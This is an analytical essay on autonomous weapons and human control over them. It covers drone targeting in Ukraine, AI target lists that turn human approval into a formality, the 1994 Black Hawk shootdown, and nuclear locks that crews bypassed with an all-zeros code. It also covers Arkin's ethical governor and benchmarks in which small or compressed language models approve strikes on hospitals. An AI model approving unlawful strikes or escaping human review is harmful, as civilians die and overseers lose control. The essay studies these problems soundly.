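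The evidence of Russian conduct in Kherson is strong, but nobody can reliably say how much more often Russian crews hit civilians than Ukrainian crews do. UN human rights monitors had recorded 395 civilian deaths from short-range drones by the end of April 2025, and about nine in ten of the casualties were in Ukrainian-controlled territory. But the monitors have little access to occupied areas, and the two armies don't face equal numbers of civilians within drone range. The commission also looked into Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians, but could not reach a conclusion because Russia would not let it in.

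### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine also uses a government points scheme to influence drone crews' choices without changing their drones. Units upload video of their strikes for officials to check, and each confirmed hit earns points that the unit can spend on drones and other equipment in an online store. According to press reports in 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points and destroying a mobile rocket launcher earned up to 50. Killing a soldier at first earned 2 points, then 6, and by late 2025 it earned 12. Capturing a soldier alive with a drone's help earned 120, partly because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange.

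This could change a crew's choices. Suppose a crew with one drone has a 10% chance of destroying a distant tank and a 50% chance of killing a nearby soldier. Attacking the tank is worth 4 points on average. If killing a soldier earns 6 points, attacking the soldier is worth 3 on average, so the crew attacks the tank. At 12 points, attacking the soldier is worth 6, so the crew chooses the soldier instead.

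Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the scheme as Ukraine's digital minister, said in 2025 that raising the reward for killing Russian infantry from 2 points to 6 had, within a month, doubled the number of soldiers killed. However, Fedorov had an interest in the scheme's success, Russia was also relying more on infantry assaults, and units may have begun to film and report kills that they previously hadn't documented.

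Some soldiers told the BBC that units were hitting already disabled vehicles or claiming other units' hits to collect points. A crew that does this isn't breaking any rule of engagement, and its orders may not have changed. Crews earn points for confirmed hits but nothing for correctly abandoning an attack when they see a farmer. The video requirement discourages abuse, because a crew that attacked a civilian would have to leave the strike out of its claims or send officials evidence of it.

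### How much the drones do alone

Most of these attacks involve little autonomy, but drones have begun to take over the final approach. In a typical system, the pilot picks a target on the video when the drone is a few hundred metres away from it. The drone then tracks the target and steers itself, so it can still hit if jamming or a hill cuts the radio link. A March 2025 CSIS study by Bondar reported that this kind of guidance could raise success rates from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

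Such a drone is still semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. But the pilot has to commit earlier. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes about 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. If a child runs up to the truck in that time, only a pilot with a working link can turn the drone away.

Russia's V2U drone can reportedly go further and select its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence examined the drone in 2025 and reported that it used a commercial Nvidia computing module and navigated by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground. It is unclear how well or how often it selects targets alone. Bondar and Mande write in one place that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", with Russia coming closest, but in another that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

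More recent evidence points towards greater autonomy. In August 2026 the *New York Times* published an article by Andrew Kramer headlined "A Drone Killed Three Ukrainians. It Was Guided Entirely by A.I.", which members of Congress later placed in the record of a hearing on military AI. Some Ukrainian manufacturers remain sceptical, and one told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

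Commanders would still choose where and when to launch a V2U, but the safety of people in Kherson would depend on what its software had learned to recognise. A malicious crew could send it over a city on purpose, and even a careful crew could cause a disaster if the software mistook buses for army trucks.

### When approval becomes a formality

Officials in all of these countries can say that people remain in charge. Cooper said in March that people would always make the "final decisions" about whether and when to shoot, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the steps leading to an attack. Critics reply that speed and volume can turn support into control even when a human remains involved.

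Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. They probably spoke at the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The witnesses listed there came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions.

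Part of the problem is the time available to check each target. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets for the first day of the Iran war. If twenty analysts had each spent 12 hours checking them, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. That might be enough to compare two satellite images and search the internet. With 10,000 targets, the same analysts would have had less than a minute and a half for each.

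Analysts may also make poor use of the time they have. The software shows them a conclusion before they have formed their own, and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a tendency called anchoring. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that we can learn little about this from standard AI tests because they don't recreate the time pressure and hierarchy of a military headquarters. The tests also miss the gradual loss of skill among people who rely on a machine. So even from an accurate test report on the software, we can learn almost nothing about how many of its mistakes the staff will catch.

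Software that makes errors less often than people can still increase the number of wrong strikes if it lets an army attack more targets. An army that attacks 500 targets with a 5% error rate makes 25 mistakes. If software cuts the error rate to 2% but lets the army attack 5,000 targets, the army makes 100 mistakes.

Some advocates have treated human review as an obstacle. In a 2021 book, an officer whom Abraham identified as the commander of Unit 8200 complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Speed is a real military reason for wanting to remove it. Soldiers often describe combat as a repeating loop of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US special operations forces, told CNN in a report carried by KTVZ that AI is greatly increasing how fast commanders must complete that loop.

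A military could test whether approval has become a formality by recording how often reviewers reject proposed targets, and how often they reject false targets deliberately added to the list. A very low overall rejection rate could mean either that reviewers approve everything or that the list is excellent, but the list's quality could not explain why reviewers approved the planted errors. Neither the Israeli nor the American military has published such figures.

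The strongest reply to the critics is that commanders often choose the time pressure themselves. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile can't delay its decision. But the school at Minab had stood behind its own walls for ten years, and a commander could have waited until the second day to strike it, or left it off the list until an analyst had looked at a recent photograph. Attacking many sites at once has military value because it gives the enemy less time to move or respond, but a general has to weigh that value against the errors that come with it, and can do so before the war starts.

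This reply only partly supports the idea that commanders decide. A general who orders 1,000 strikes on the first day, or an officer who sets Lavender's threshold and allows 20 seconds for each name, has made a real and very consequential decision, but it is a decision about a quantity. If the reviewers approve whatever appears on their screens, the software's ranking determines which houses the bombs hit.

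## Does written doctrine govern what units do?

The Israeli military says its analysts must verify every target independently, while Abraham's sources described a check that took about 20 seconds. If the sources are right, an outsider who read only the rules would have badly misjudged how officers chose targets. Several scholars of armed forces think such gaps are normal because a unit's conduct depends mostly on habits that may be much older than its manual. If so, rewriting doctrine is a weak way to control autonomous weapons.

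### Similar manuals, different wars

In *The Soul of Armies*, political scientist Austin Long compared the US Army, the US Marine Corps and the British Army. He used archives on Vietnam and Kenya and his experience advising the military in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to SIWPS's *Austin Long Releases New Book The Soul of Armies*. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's review, *Considering the Soul of Armies* (2017), Long set out to explain why American and British manuals on fighting insurgents resembled each other and changed little over the decades, but the forces that used them fought differently.

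Long's explanation is culture, which he traces to the wars each service was fighting when it became a profession. The US Army's "first war" in this sense was the Civil War, and for generations afterwards the service prepared officers to lead huge conscript armies with plenty of firepower. Some Marines specialised in amphibious landings, and others had a tradition of fighting "small wars" against irregular fighters.

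In Vietnam the Army relied heavily on large sweeps and artillery. The Marines did some of this too, but they also sent squads of about a dozen men to live in villages with local militia. Culture may not explain the whole difference, because many Marines served on a crowded coastal plain, while Army units often fought North Vietnamese regulars in the highlands. Long concludes that winning depends much more on local conditions than on doctrine or operations.

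A military culture that suits counterinsurgency may not produce restraint. In Kenya in the 1950s, the British Army was good at small patrols and working with the police. But the colonial authorities it supported hanged more than 1,000 people and held tens of thousands in camps, where guards tortured many of them.

### Where the manual comes from

In *Imagining War*, Elizabeth Kier studies an earlier step, the choice of doctrine. She argues that French officers between the wars wrote a cautious doctrine because they thought one-year conscripts could manage nothing else. This explanation works only if the officers really believed the conscripts were so limited. Kier tests it against two rival explanations, that armies choose doctrines to serve their own organisational interests and that they choose them in response to foreign threats.

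She gives her evidence more briefly in a chapter of *The Culture of National Security* (edited by Katzenstein, 1996). She recommends finding out what an army believes by reading its training manuals, academy courses, journals and internal letters, and by noting whose opinions other officers treat as deviant. For most of the 1920s, the French army planned to attack into Germany. Its plans became clearly defensive in 1929, before Hitler took power or Germany rearmed, and the generals repeatedly gave the shorter term of conscription as the reason.

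Her best evidence that French officers were sincere comes from before 1914. French intelligence reported that Germany would put reservists in its front line. The officers dismissed the reports because they thought reservists couldn't attack, and so underestimated the German offensive by at least 680,000 soldiers. An army gains nothing from underestimating an attack, so the officers probably believed what they said about reservists and weren't just arguing for longer conscription.

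In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, Porch disagrees that doctrine caused the defeat and blames the French and British armies for executing their doctrines badly. Neither he nor Kier gives written doctrine much independent influence, because Kier argues that officers' beliefs shaped it and Porch argues that the troops failed to carry it out.

Hull (2005) argues in *Absolute destruction* that the Imperial German Army's habits, which no civilian institution effectively checked, drove it to seek the total destruction of its enemies. In German South-West Africa, now Namibia, General Lothar von Trotha tried in August 1904 to surround and destroy the Herero, who had risen against colonial rule. Most of them escaped. His troops chased them into a desert and kept them from the waterholes, and in October he proclaimed that his men would shoot any Herero found in the colony. Most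 of the Herero died. In Hull's reading, the troops were already doing what the proclamation described, because officers had learned to seek one annihilating battle and, if it failed, to use more force.

Häussler's *The Herero Genocide* puts more weight on the colonial state's weakness and military failures. The two explanations fit together fairly well, since the routines Hull describes did the most harm when the military was failing. The German General Staff's 1902 handbook on the laws of war is a harder problem for the idea that habit outweighs doctrine, because it warned officers against excessive humanitarianism. Habit and written guidance encouraged the same conduct, so we can't tell which the officers were following.

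### Practical drift

The clearest case of habit displacing a written rule is the accident of 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and an American AWACS radar aircraft was supposed to be controlling both flights.

Scott Snook, an Army officer who taught at West Point, explained the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000) through what he called practical drift, "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write rules for days when units depend closely on one another. On most days they don't, so each unit replaces the rules that seem pointless with quicker routines of its own. Nothing goes wrong, and newcomers learn the routines as normal practice. When the units do have to depend on one another, each assumes that the others are still following the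 original rules.

Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* describes several such routines in the no-fly zone the F-15s were patrolling.

| Official procedure | Local routine | Result on 14 April |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before other allied aircraft enter | Helicopters could go in early, because they often flew to a town just inside the border; nobody told the fighter pilots | The Black Hawks entered about an hour before the F-15s |
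| A second AWACS controller takes over aircraft inside the zone | The first controller kept the helicopters, probably because they rarely went far in | The second controller didn't know that they were there |
| Aircraft change radio frequency inside the zone | Helicopters stayed on the old frequency, because their radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming equipment | The two flights couldn't hear each other |
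| Pilots receive a list of the day's flights | The F-16 squadron's leader had made a point of obtaining helicopter schedules; the F-15 squadron's leader had not | The F-15 pilots expected no friendly helicopters |

That day the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone, where mountains hid them from radar. The lead F-15 pilot made one fast pass and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-designed helicopter. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", meaning only that he saw two helicopters.

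Commanders knew that practice in the zone had moved away from what AWACS crews learned at home in Oklahoma, so they put experienced staff on each new crew's first flight to explain how things were done there. On 14 April, one of these staff members was on a break in the galley and another was napping.

The rules of engagement were deliberately cautious, but briefings had simplified them, and some pilots didn't know all the conditions for firing. In *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, Eflein quotes the Air Force secretary, who had given assurance a year earlier that peacekeeping flights needed no special training because "pre-mission briefings are sufficient".

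Command culture also overrode a written rule in a less innocent way than the sensible shortcuts Snook describes. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's investigators, notes that F-15 pilots had to report any unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS who could stop an attack. The operations director had repeated this rule about a week before the shootdown, after F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an intercept. The two pilots in the shootdown did not contact that officer. Officials blamed poor discipline and mentioned a fierce rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who were due in the zone soon and might have shot down the aircraft instead.

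Equipment also contributed, because the F-15s' electronic queries failed to identify the helicopters as friendly. Air Force analysts never found out why. The Black Hawks were using the wrong code, but the analysts concluded that in some query sequences this should have made no difference.

An autonomous weapon keeps applying the rules that people entered, even where a squadron's practice would have drifted from them. A drone programmed to patrol the same zone according to the written orders would have treated the Black Hawks as intruders, because no friendly aircraft were supposed to be there before the fighters. But if it couldn't fire until the officer aboard the AWACS cleared it to, it would also have obeyed the reporting rule that the pilots skipped. This consistency protects people when a crew has abandoned a good rule, but it is dangerous when a crew has made an exception that nobody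 recorded.

### What makes soldiers hold back

If culture matters this much, it helps to know which parts of it a government can change. *The Roots of Restraint in War*, Terry and McQuinn's 2018 report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, drew on surveys of 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. Andrew Bell, who led that research, has also studied American officers.

**Training** has the best evidence behind it, and the amount matters. Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, surveyed 1,126 US officer trainees at the start or end of their courses and asked whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. West Point cadets get four years of training with a lot of law and ethics, and those at the end were clearly more willing than those at the start. Trainees on part-time university programmes and a three-month course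 showed little difference. Civilian students didn't differ either, so the change among cadets was probably not just a result of growing up. But Bell compared different people at the start and end, and people who choose West Point may respond differently to such teaching.

Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. Christopher Warner and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour in a study of an American brigade in Iraq, published in *The Lancet* in 2011. After leaders discussed film clips about battlefield ethics with their soldiers, the share who admitted needlessly damaging civilian property fell from 13.6% to 5%. The researchers did not compare these soldiers with an untrained group over the same months, so less fighting might explain part of the fall.

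Soldiers who give the right answers in a classroom may not act on them when exhausted. Instructors at Australia's Royal Military College deprived cadets of sleep and food for a week, then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts, and many went along. The college now includes this kind of stress in its ethics training.

Legal advice works best when fellow soldiers agree with it. Bell asked Australian soldiers whether they would advise their commander to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area. Some read that the unit's lawyer considered the attack illegal, some that most of the unit considered it unethical, and some read both. Officers turned against the attack most strongly when they read both, while lower ranks responded less in every condition. In a related experiment, opinions shifted nearly as much when half the unit held a view as when three-quarters did. But soldiers in both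 armies rated military lawyers poorly as teachers, because few of the lawyers had been in combat.

Punishment has some effect. Soldiers worried much more about their own country's military law than about international law, but "army values" and informal norms influenced them more than either. Informal norms can also make punishment ineffective. Australia held 11 formal inquiries into hazing and other abuse in its forces between 1971 and 2009, but new cases kept appearing. After the Black Hawk shootdown, commanders investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, who was acquitted. Both pilots received letters of reprimand.

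**Promotion and praise** are harder to study. Terry and McQuinn found that soldiers' careers and the respect they receive clearly depend on how well they live up to army values. Bell asked American veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan whether their leader had told them that protecting civilians was part of who they were as soldiers. Veterans who said yes reported that their units gave much higher priority to protecting civilians, even after Bell controlled for enemy threat, time under fire and population density. This is the most direct evidence that what a superior praises affects conduct. However, each veteran described both the leader and the unit, so those who admired their leader might have described both too favorably. The study also measured priorities rather than deaths.

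The ICRC's *Military Training in International Humanitarian Law*, the full report behind Bell's article, found that wanting to win and wanting to keep their friends alive both pull soldiers away from restraint.

### Hegseth and the lawyers

Since 2025 Pete Hegseth has changed several of these things. In February 2025 he removed the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, whose staffs advise commanders on matters including targets. A month later, the press reported plans to close the Pentagon's civilian-harm offices, including a centre that Congress had written into law. He had cut that work back sharply by the time of the Minab strike. In September 2025 he told hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement".

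Hegseth argues that such rules make soldiers hesitate, get them killed and prolong wars, and that commanders know the battlefield better than lawyers do. He said he had replaced the senior lawyers because he did not want "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief", and complained that such officers had traditionally chosen one another. His views go back to his military service. In *The War on Warriors* (2024) he recalls that a military lawyer in Iraq briefed his platoon on when they could shoot a man carrying a grenade launcher, and that he told his men to ignore the advice. If he remembers it correctly, a lieutenant cancelled a rule of engagement in a few sentences, which shows that written doctrine does not always govern what units are told to do.

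In 2019, when he was a television presenter, he lobbied President Trump on behalf of soldiers accused or convicted of war crimes. Trump pardoned two of them that November.

Critics think the lawyers who remain will learn to stay quiet. Former military lawyers formed a working group in response to the dismissals. Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, wrote that getting rid of lawyers is what you do when you plan to break the law. Defenders of the civilian-harm offices also argue on military grounds that a strike on the wrong house wastes a weapon and may make new enemies.

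No published study has shown that these changes altered how units behave. American strikes in Somalia increased, but the looser strike rules could explain that, and it is unclear whether the missing specialists would have prevented the Minab strike. Removing lawyers may also change little if a government is already willing to ignore their advice. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at Southern Command had warned that the boat strikes could be unlawful and had been overruled by more senior officials.

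Bell's findings give some reason to expect an effect, though perhaps a slow one. The leaders in his survey were officers whom soldiers saw every day. A captain who spent four years at West Point absorbing one view of civilians probably won't drop it after a politician's speech. If Hegseth's views spread, it will be mainly through what the academies teach and whom the services promote. The change could come much faster in operations he approves himself.

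### Weak commanders and clever machines in China

Chinese military newspapers have complained for about a decade of the "five incapables", meaning that some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in China, collected many such complaints in a 2019 article. China last fought a major war in 1979, so hardly any of its serving officers have commanded in one.

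Some Chinese strategists hope that AI can make up for this by assessing the battlefield, predicting the enemy's moves and recommending a plan. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American specialist Elsa Kania described this interest and suggested that Chinese forces might rely on such systems partly because they doubted their own personnel. French generals between the world wars had reasoned similarly about their conscripts.

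Western mission command puts more trust in junior officers. Simonetti and Tripodi quote a US Marine Corps manual that says a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation". They would let machines speed up observing, interpreting and acting, but keep human judgement in the decision itself. In China, a political officer shares authority with the commander of each unit, and the Communist Party has reasons to prefer officers who don't improvise. Software that recommends the same answer to every brigade would suit that system.

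The contrast is probably less sharp in practice. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read dozens of Chinese articles on military AI and reported in 2024 that many of their authors worried the technology would be unreliable or hard to control. These articles show what Chinese officers debate, which may be very different from what their units do. Western commanders, too, don't always practise the mission command they teach. It isn't clear which tradition would use autonomous weapons with more restraint, because a strict central command could keep thousands of them switched off or send the same mistaken setting to all of them.

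### An order in Khost

Mission command also depends on the junior officer being right. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, intercepted radio calls indicated that the enemy was tracking the platoon and getting closer. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported movement, and his machine-gunners confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place, wounding two Rangers.

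He had air support, good communications, elite soldiers and, as he puts it, decades of doctrine. Nobody in his account broke a rule or ignored a warning. His sources agreed, but they may not have been independent, since men who have just heard that the enemy is close are more likely to see an enemy in any movement. The *Vincennes* crew's shared belief that an airliner was descending may have had a similar origin.

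Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, because machines calculate but can't judge intentions. His story doesn't prove this, since human judgement failed in it. He accepts that AI might have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. The story better supports an argument based on responsibility. Ramos told his commander immediately that the decision had been his, and a commander who hears that knows whom to question and what to correct.

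He also allows that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered surroundings such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace. The no-fly zone over Iraq in 1994 was structured airspace, with a daily list of flights, assigned codes and a radar aircraft overhead. An autonomous fighter working from the F-15 pilots' list would have treated the area as free of friendly helicopters.

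## When do limits built into the machine decide the outcome?

A squadron can drift away from its written rules, and a lieutenant can tell his platoon to ignore a lawyer, but a lock on the weapon itself is harder to ignore. Governments have sometimes built limits into weapons because they did not trust people to follow orders, training or habit. These cases are the best argument for relying on design over command.

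### Locks on nuclear weapons

In late 1960, members of Congress visited NATO airfields in Europe and saw German fighter-bombers ready for take-off with American nuclear bombs attached. The bombs were legally under American control, which in practice meant that a young American soldier with a rifle stood near them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for the nuclear weapons in Europe. These are switches inside a weapon that stop anyone from arming it without the right code. Later versions also disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

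Minuteman missiles in the United States had a related lock in the underground launch centre. The crew had to "enable" a missile before it would accept a launch command. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s who later studied nuclear security at Princeton, claimed that until 1977 the lock's code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. In an earlier account, quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, he wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, had chosen the zeros to get around the safeguard. Robert McNamara, who had insisted on the locks as defense secretary, was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him.

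The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by quoting the Air Force's manuals. In the 1973 manual, the code switches are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for dialling in a different code before the crew turns the enable switch, although the 1978 checklist does.

The manuals are good evidence for Blair's account, although the zeros might have been a resting position while the equipment supplied the real code. Who had the code matters more than its exact digits. Blair also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes removing the enable code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". So before 1977, the crews had everything they needed to launch.

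The lock's eight decimal switches allow 100 million combinations, but they only stop people who don't know the code. Before 1977, the command could therefore make the lock useless without changing the hardware. Afterwards, a crew received the code only as part of a launch order. Air Force Global Strike Command describes a similar arrangement for today's Minuteman III, in which the codes come from outside and the crew members must also vote to launch. A missile commander who wanted to restore the crews' earlier independence would have to obtain the codes or replace the panels, since a memo to the crews would not be enough.

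Strategic Air Command made the change mainly to save money. It wanted fewer crew members working more shifts each, so it decided to let one of the two people on duty sleep. According to Blair, crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in violation of the rule that two people must watch each other. The new panels made up for a written rule that crews were already breaking.

The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Navy had resisted such locks in the 1960s because they implied that its senior officers might disobey orders. The locks do not restrain a president, who can order the military to send out the code. Similarly, if only headquarters could change an autonomous weapon's search boundary, a reckless captain could not widen the search, but a reckless general at headquarters still could.

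### Mines that expire

No order can stop a landmine once soldiers have laid it. It explodes under whoever steps on it, possibly decades after the war has ended. In the formula for wrong attacks, r × A × T × p, the main problem is T, how long the weapon keeps working.

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby-traps, limits T for anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter. At least 90% of them must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that permanently disables it, for example when a battery runs down, so that no more than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days.

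If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, but no more than 10 may still work after 120 days. If all 1,000 survived that long, the back-up could fail in at most 1% of them.

Armies can control hand-laid anti-personnel mines by design or by command. They can use mines that meet the same time limits, or long-lasting mines inside a marked area if they keep civilians out with fences or other means, monitor the area and clear it before they leave. The drafters recognised that fences and patrols depend on holding the ground, so they excused an army from these duties if enemy action forces it out. A mine that needs a battery still stops working when the battery runs down, no matter who holds the ground.

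American presidents tightened the rules on where US forces could use anti-personnel mines in 2014, loosened them in 2020 and tightened them again in 2022. None of these decisions changed the timers in the mines already in stock, so the limit built into those mines stayed the same under all three presidents.

A time limit built into a mine depends on the timer working. The United States scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and its tests suggested that only about a dozen would fail. Congress's investigators reported in 2002 that a clearance company had found nearly 2,000 unexploded ones in a single sector of Kuwait. Many may have had dead batteries, but the people clearing them couldn't assume so.

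Governments also had to agree to the limits. The protocol let them postpone the time limits by up to nine years for mines they already had, and Belarus made a declaration under this clause, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruction or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". Even if a mine meets every requirement, either a soldier or a child can set it off during its first 30 days, so commanders still determine much of the harm by choosing where to scatter it.

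### Where orders arrive too late

An order can change what a weapon does only if someone has time to give it and a way to deliver it. Some tanks carry systems that shoot down incoming rockets. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away and averaging 200 metres a second arrives in half a second. A person needs about half that time to press a button after seeing a flash. The tank's commander can decide beforehand whether to switch the system on. After that, the outcome depends on what its engineers designed it to treat as a rocket and whether it can detect friendly soldiers beside the tank.

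In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre expects this problem to spread. He argues that armies will answer drone swarms with more autonomy of their own, until people can no longer supervise everything the software does and have to trust it.

Distance and jamming, like speed, can prevent people from intervening. Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition on a nine-hour flight and the two sides agree to a ceasefire in the second hour. If jamming has cut the link, the order to stop can't get through. Only a limit built in or set before launch, such as a boundary or an earlier end time, can still prevent an attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy, because a drone that needs an operator is useless without a link. It also points out that nobody can recall the weapon in that situation.

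Computer worms are an extreme example, because the people who release them usually lose control of most copies. Scharre compares Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges, with NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017. Stuxnet had infected computers in 150 countries by 2010, but its built-in safeguards kept it from damaging them. It looked for one particular arrangement of industrial equipment and stopped spreading after a set date. NotPetya had no such safeguards and did about $10 billion of damage around the world. Stuxnet's safeguards presumably began as orders to keep the attack narrow, but once the worms were released, only their code determined what they damaged.

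Drones that run the same software also make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 drone pilots each have a 1% chance of misreading an unfamiliar sight, and their mistakes are independent. On average 10 of them will misread it, and almost never more than 30. If 1,000 drones instead share one program, which has a 1% chance of misreading that sight, the average is still 10 mistakes, but 99 times out of 100 no drone misreads it, and the other time all 1,000 do. A commander who has seen the program succeed many times may have seen no sign of the fault.

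In February 2007, a shared software fault disabled the navigation and much of the communications of F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan as they crossed the International Date Line. Their pilots had to follow the tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. The Patriot batteries of 2003 also shared a flaw, overly broad criteria for recognising missiles. Training can spread a mistake through a whole force too, as it did when the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system. But people vary, and one crew may hesitate where another fires. Engineers can, however, correct every copy of a program at once, and they had a fix for the F-22 within days.

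### Arkin's governor

If orders may not reach a weapon in time, engineers could try programming the law into it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked on this for the US Army in the late 2000s. He proposed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It would sit between the software that issues the command to attack and the weapon that carries it out.

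The governor checks each proposed attack against two lists. One contains prohibitions, such as attacking a hospital, and the other contains obligations that come from the rules of engagement and the mission. The weapon may fire only if

no prohibition applies **and** at least one obligation applies

So the default is to hold fire, and an attack must be more than legal to go ahead. If an attack passes, the governor searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the least harm to civilians, and cancels the attack if the harm would still be excessive. An operator could overrule the governor, but only by explicitly accepting responsibility.

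Arkin thought such a machine might eventually behave better than soldiers. It would feel no anger or fear, and it could wait to be shot at before firing because it had no life to protect. He cited a 2006 Army survey in which about 10% of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. A governor also would not drift from its written rules the way the F-15 squadron did over Iraq.

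He and his colleagues tested the idea in simulation. One scenario came from a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, in which American officers decided not to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated drone also found fighters in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries were on its list of prohibited targets. But the programmers had identified the place as a cemetery for it. A governor that blocks attacks on schools would not have helped at Minab if its database had still listed the school as a naval building.

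Some rules are hard to put on a list. American forces may fire in self-defence at someone who shows "hostile intent", which the standing rules define as the threat of imminent use of force, where "imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate. Suppose a drone sees a man digging beside a road at night. A programmer could write a rule that digging, darkness and a road together mean a bomb. That rule would catch some bombers, but also farmers who irrigate at night because that is when the electricity for their pumps comes on. The programmer could add an exception for farmers, but then the drone would have to recognise them, and bombers would start disguising themselves as farmers.

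The deeper difficulty in coding "hostile intent" is that people disagree about when it is present. The captains of the *Vincennes* and the *Sides* had the same rules and saw the same airliner, but only one judged it a threat. Engineers can't measure how often a program detects hostile intent correctly unless someone can say which cases were real. "Civilian" is hard to code for another reason. The law defines a civilian as anyone who is not a member of the armed forces or a similar group, and it requires soldiers to assume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, so a machine would need a number for how much doubt is enough.

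### AI models and the law of war

Large language models seem to offer a way around the coding problem because they can read a rule in ordinary English and apply it to a new situation. Several research groups tested this in 2025 and 2026. None tested a weapon, but armies already use such models to help find and rank targets.

The models answer questions about the rules fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, many of them small or old, on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%. The models were better at spotting stated facts and limits than at resolving ambiguity or weighing harm to civilians against military advantage. The questions had only three options each, and some concerned matters like officers' financial disclosures. Johns and colleagues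 say that high scores do not show that a model is ready for autonomous use.

Models also usually refuse requests that are plainly illegal, though real orders are rarely so plainly illegal. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, asked eight models for help with violations of the law of war, such as targeting civilians. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), most models refused more than 90% of the 322 requests, and the best refused more than 98%.

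In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on scenarios closer to real decisions. They anonymised 136 episodes from wars since 1945 and asked each model for a plan. Three AI judges then decided by majority vote whether each plan was legal, using checklists written by military lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, complying with the law 92% of the time. The other five large models scored between 76% and 89%, and the three small models between 31% and 39%. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

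A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily more lawful when it answers. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of the scenarios and Claude 8%, but Claude complied with the law more often. The judges were among the nine models tested, which may have raised the large models' scores.

Small models matter because a drone has little room for computers and can't rely on a link to a data centre. To fit a model into less memory, engineers can store its internal numbers less precisely, for example with 4 bits each instead of 16. Li and colleagues tried this and measured how often the models complied with the law:

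| Small model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 23.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 27.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% |

The scenarios stayed the same, and the only change was whether the models were compressed. Compression worsened their military decisions and reduced their compliance even more. Llama's score for decision quality dropped by about 40%, and its compliance by about 75%. A commander who received the compressed version in an update might not know that anything had changed. Even the uncompressed small models would be poor choices for a weapon, so the result is more a warning about compression than a prediction of how real drones would behave.

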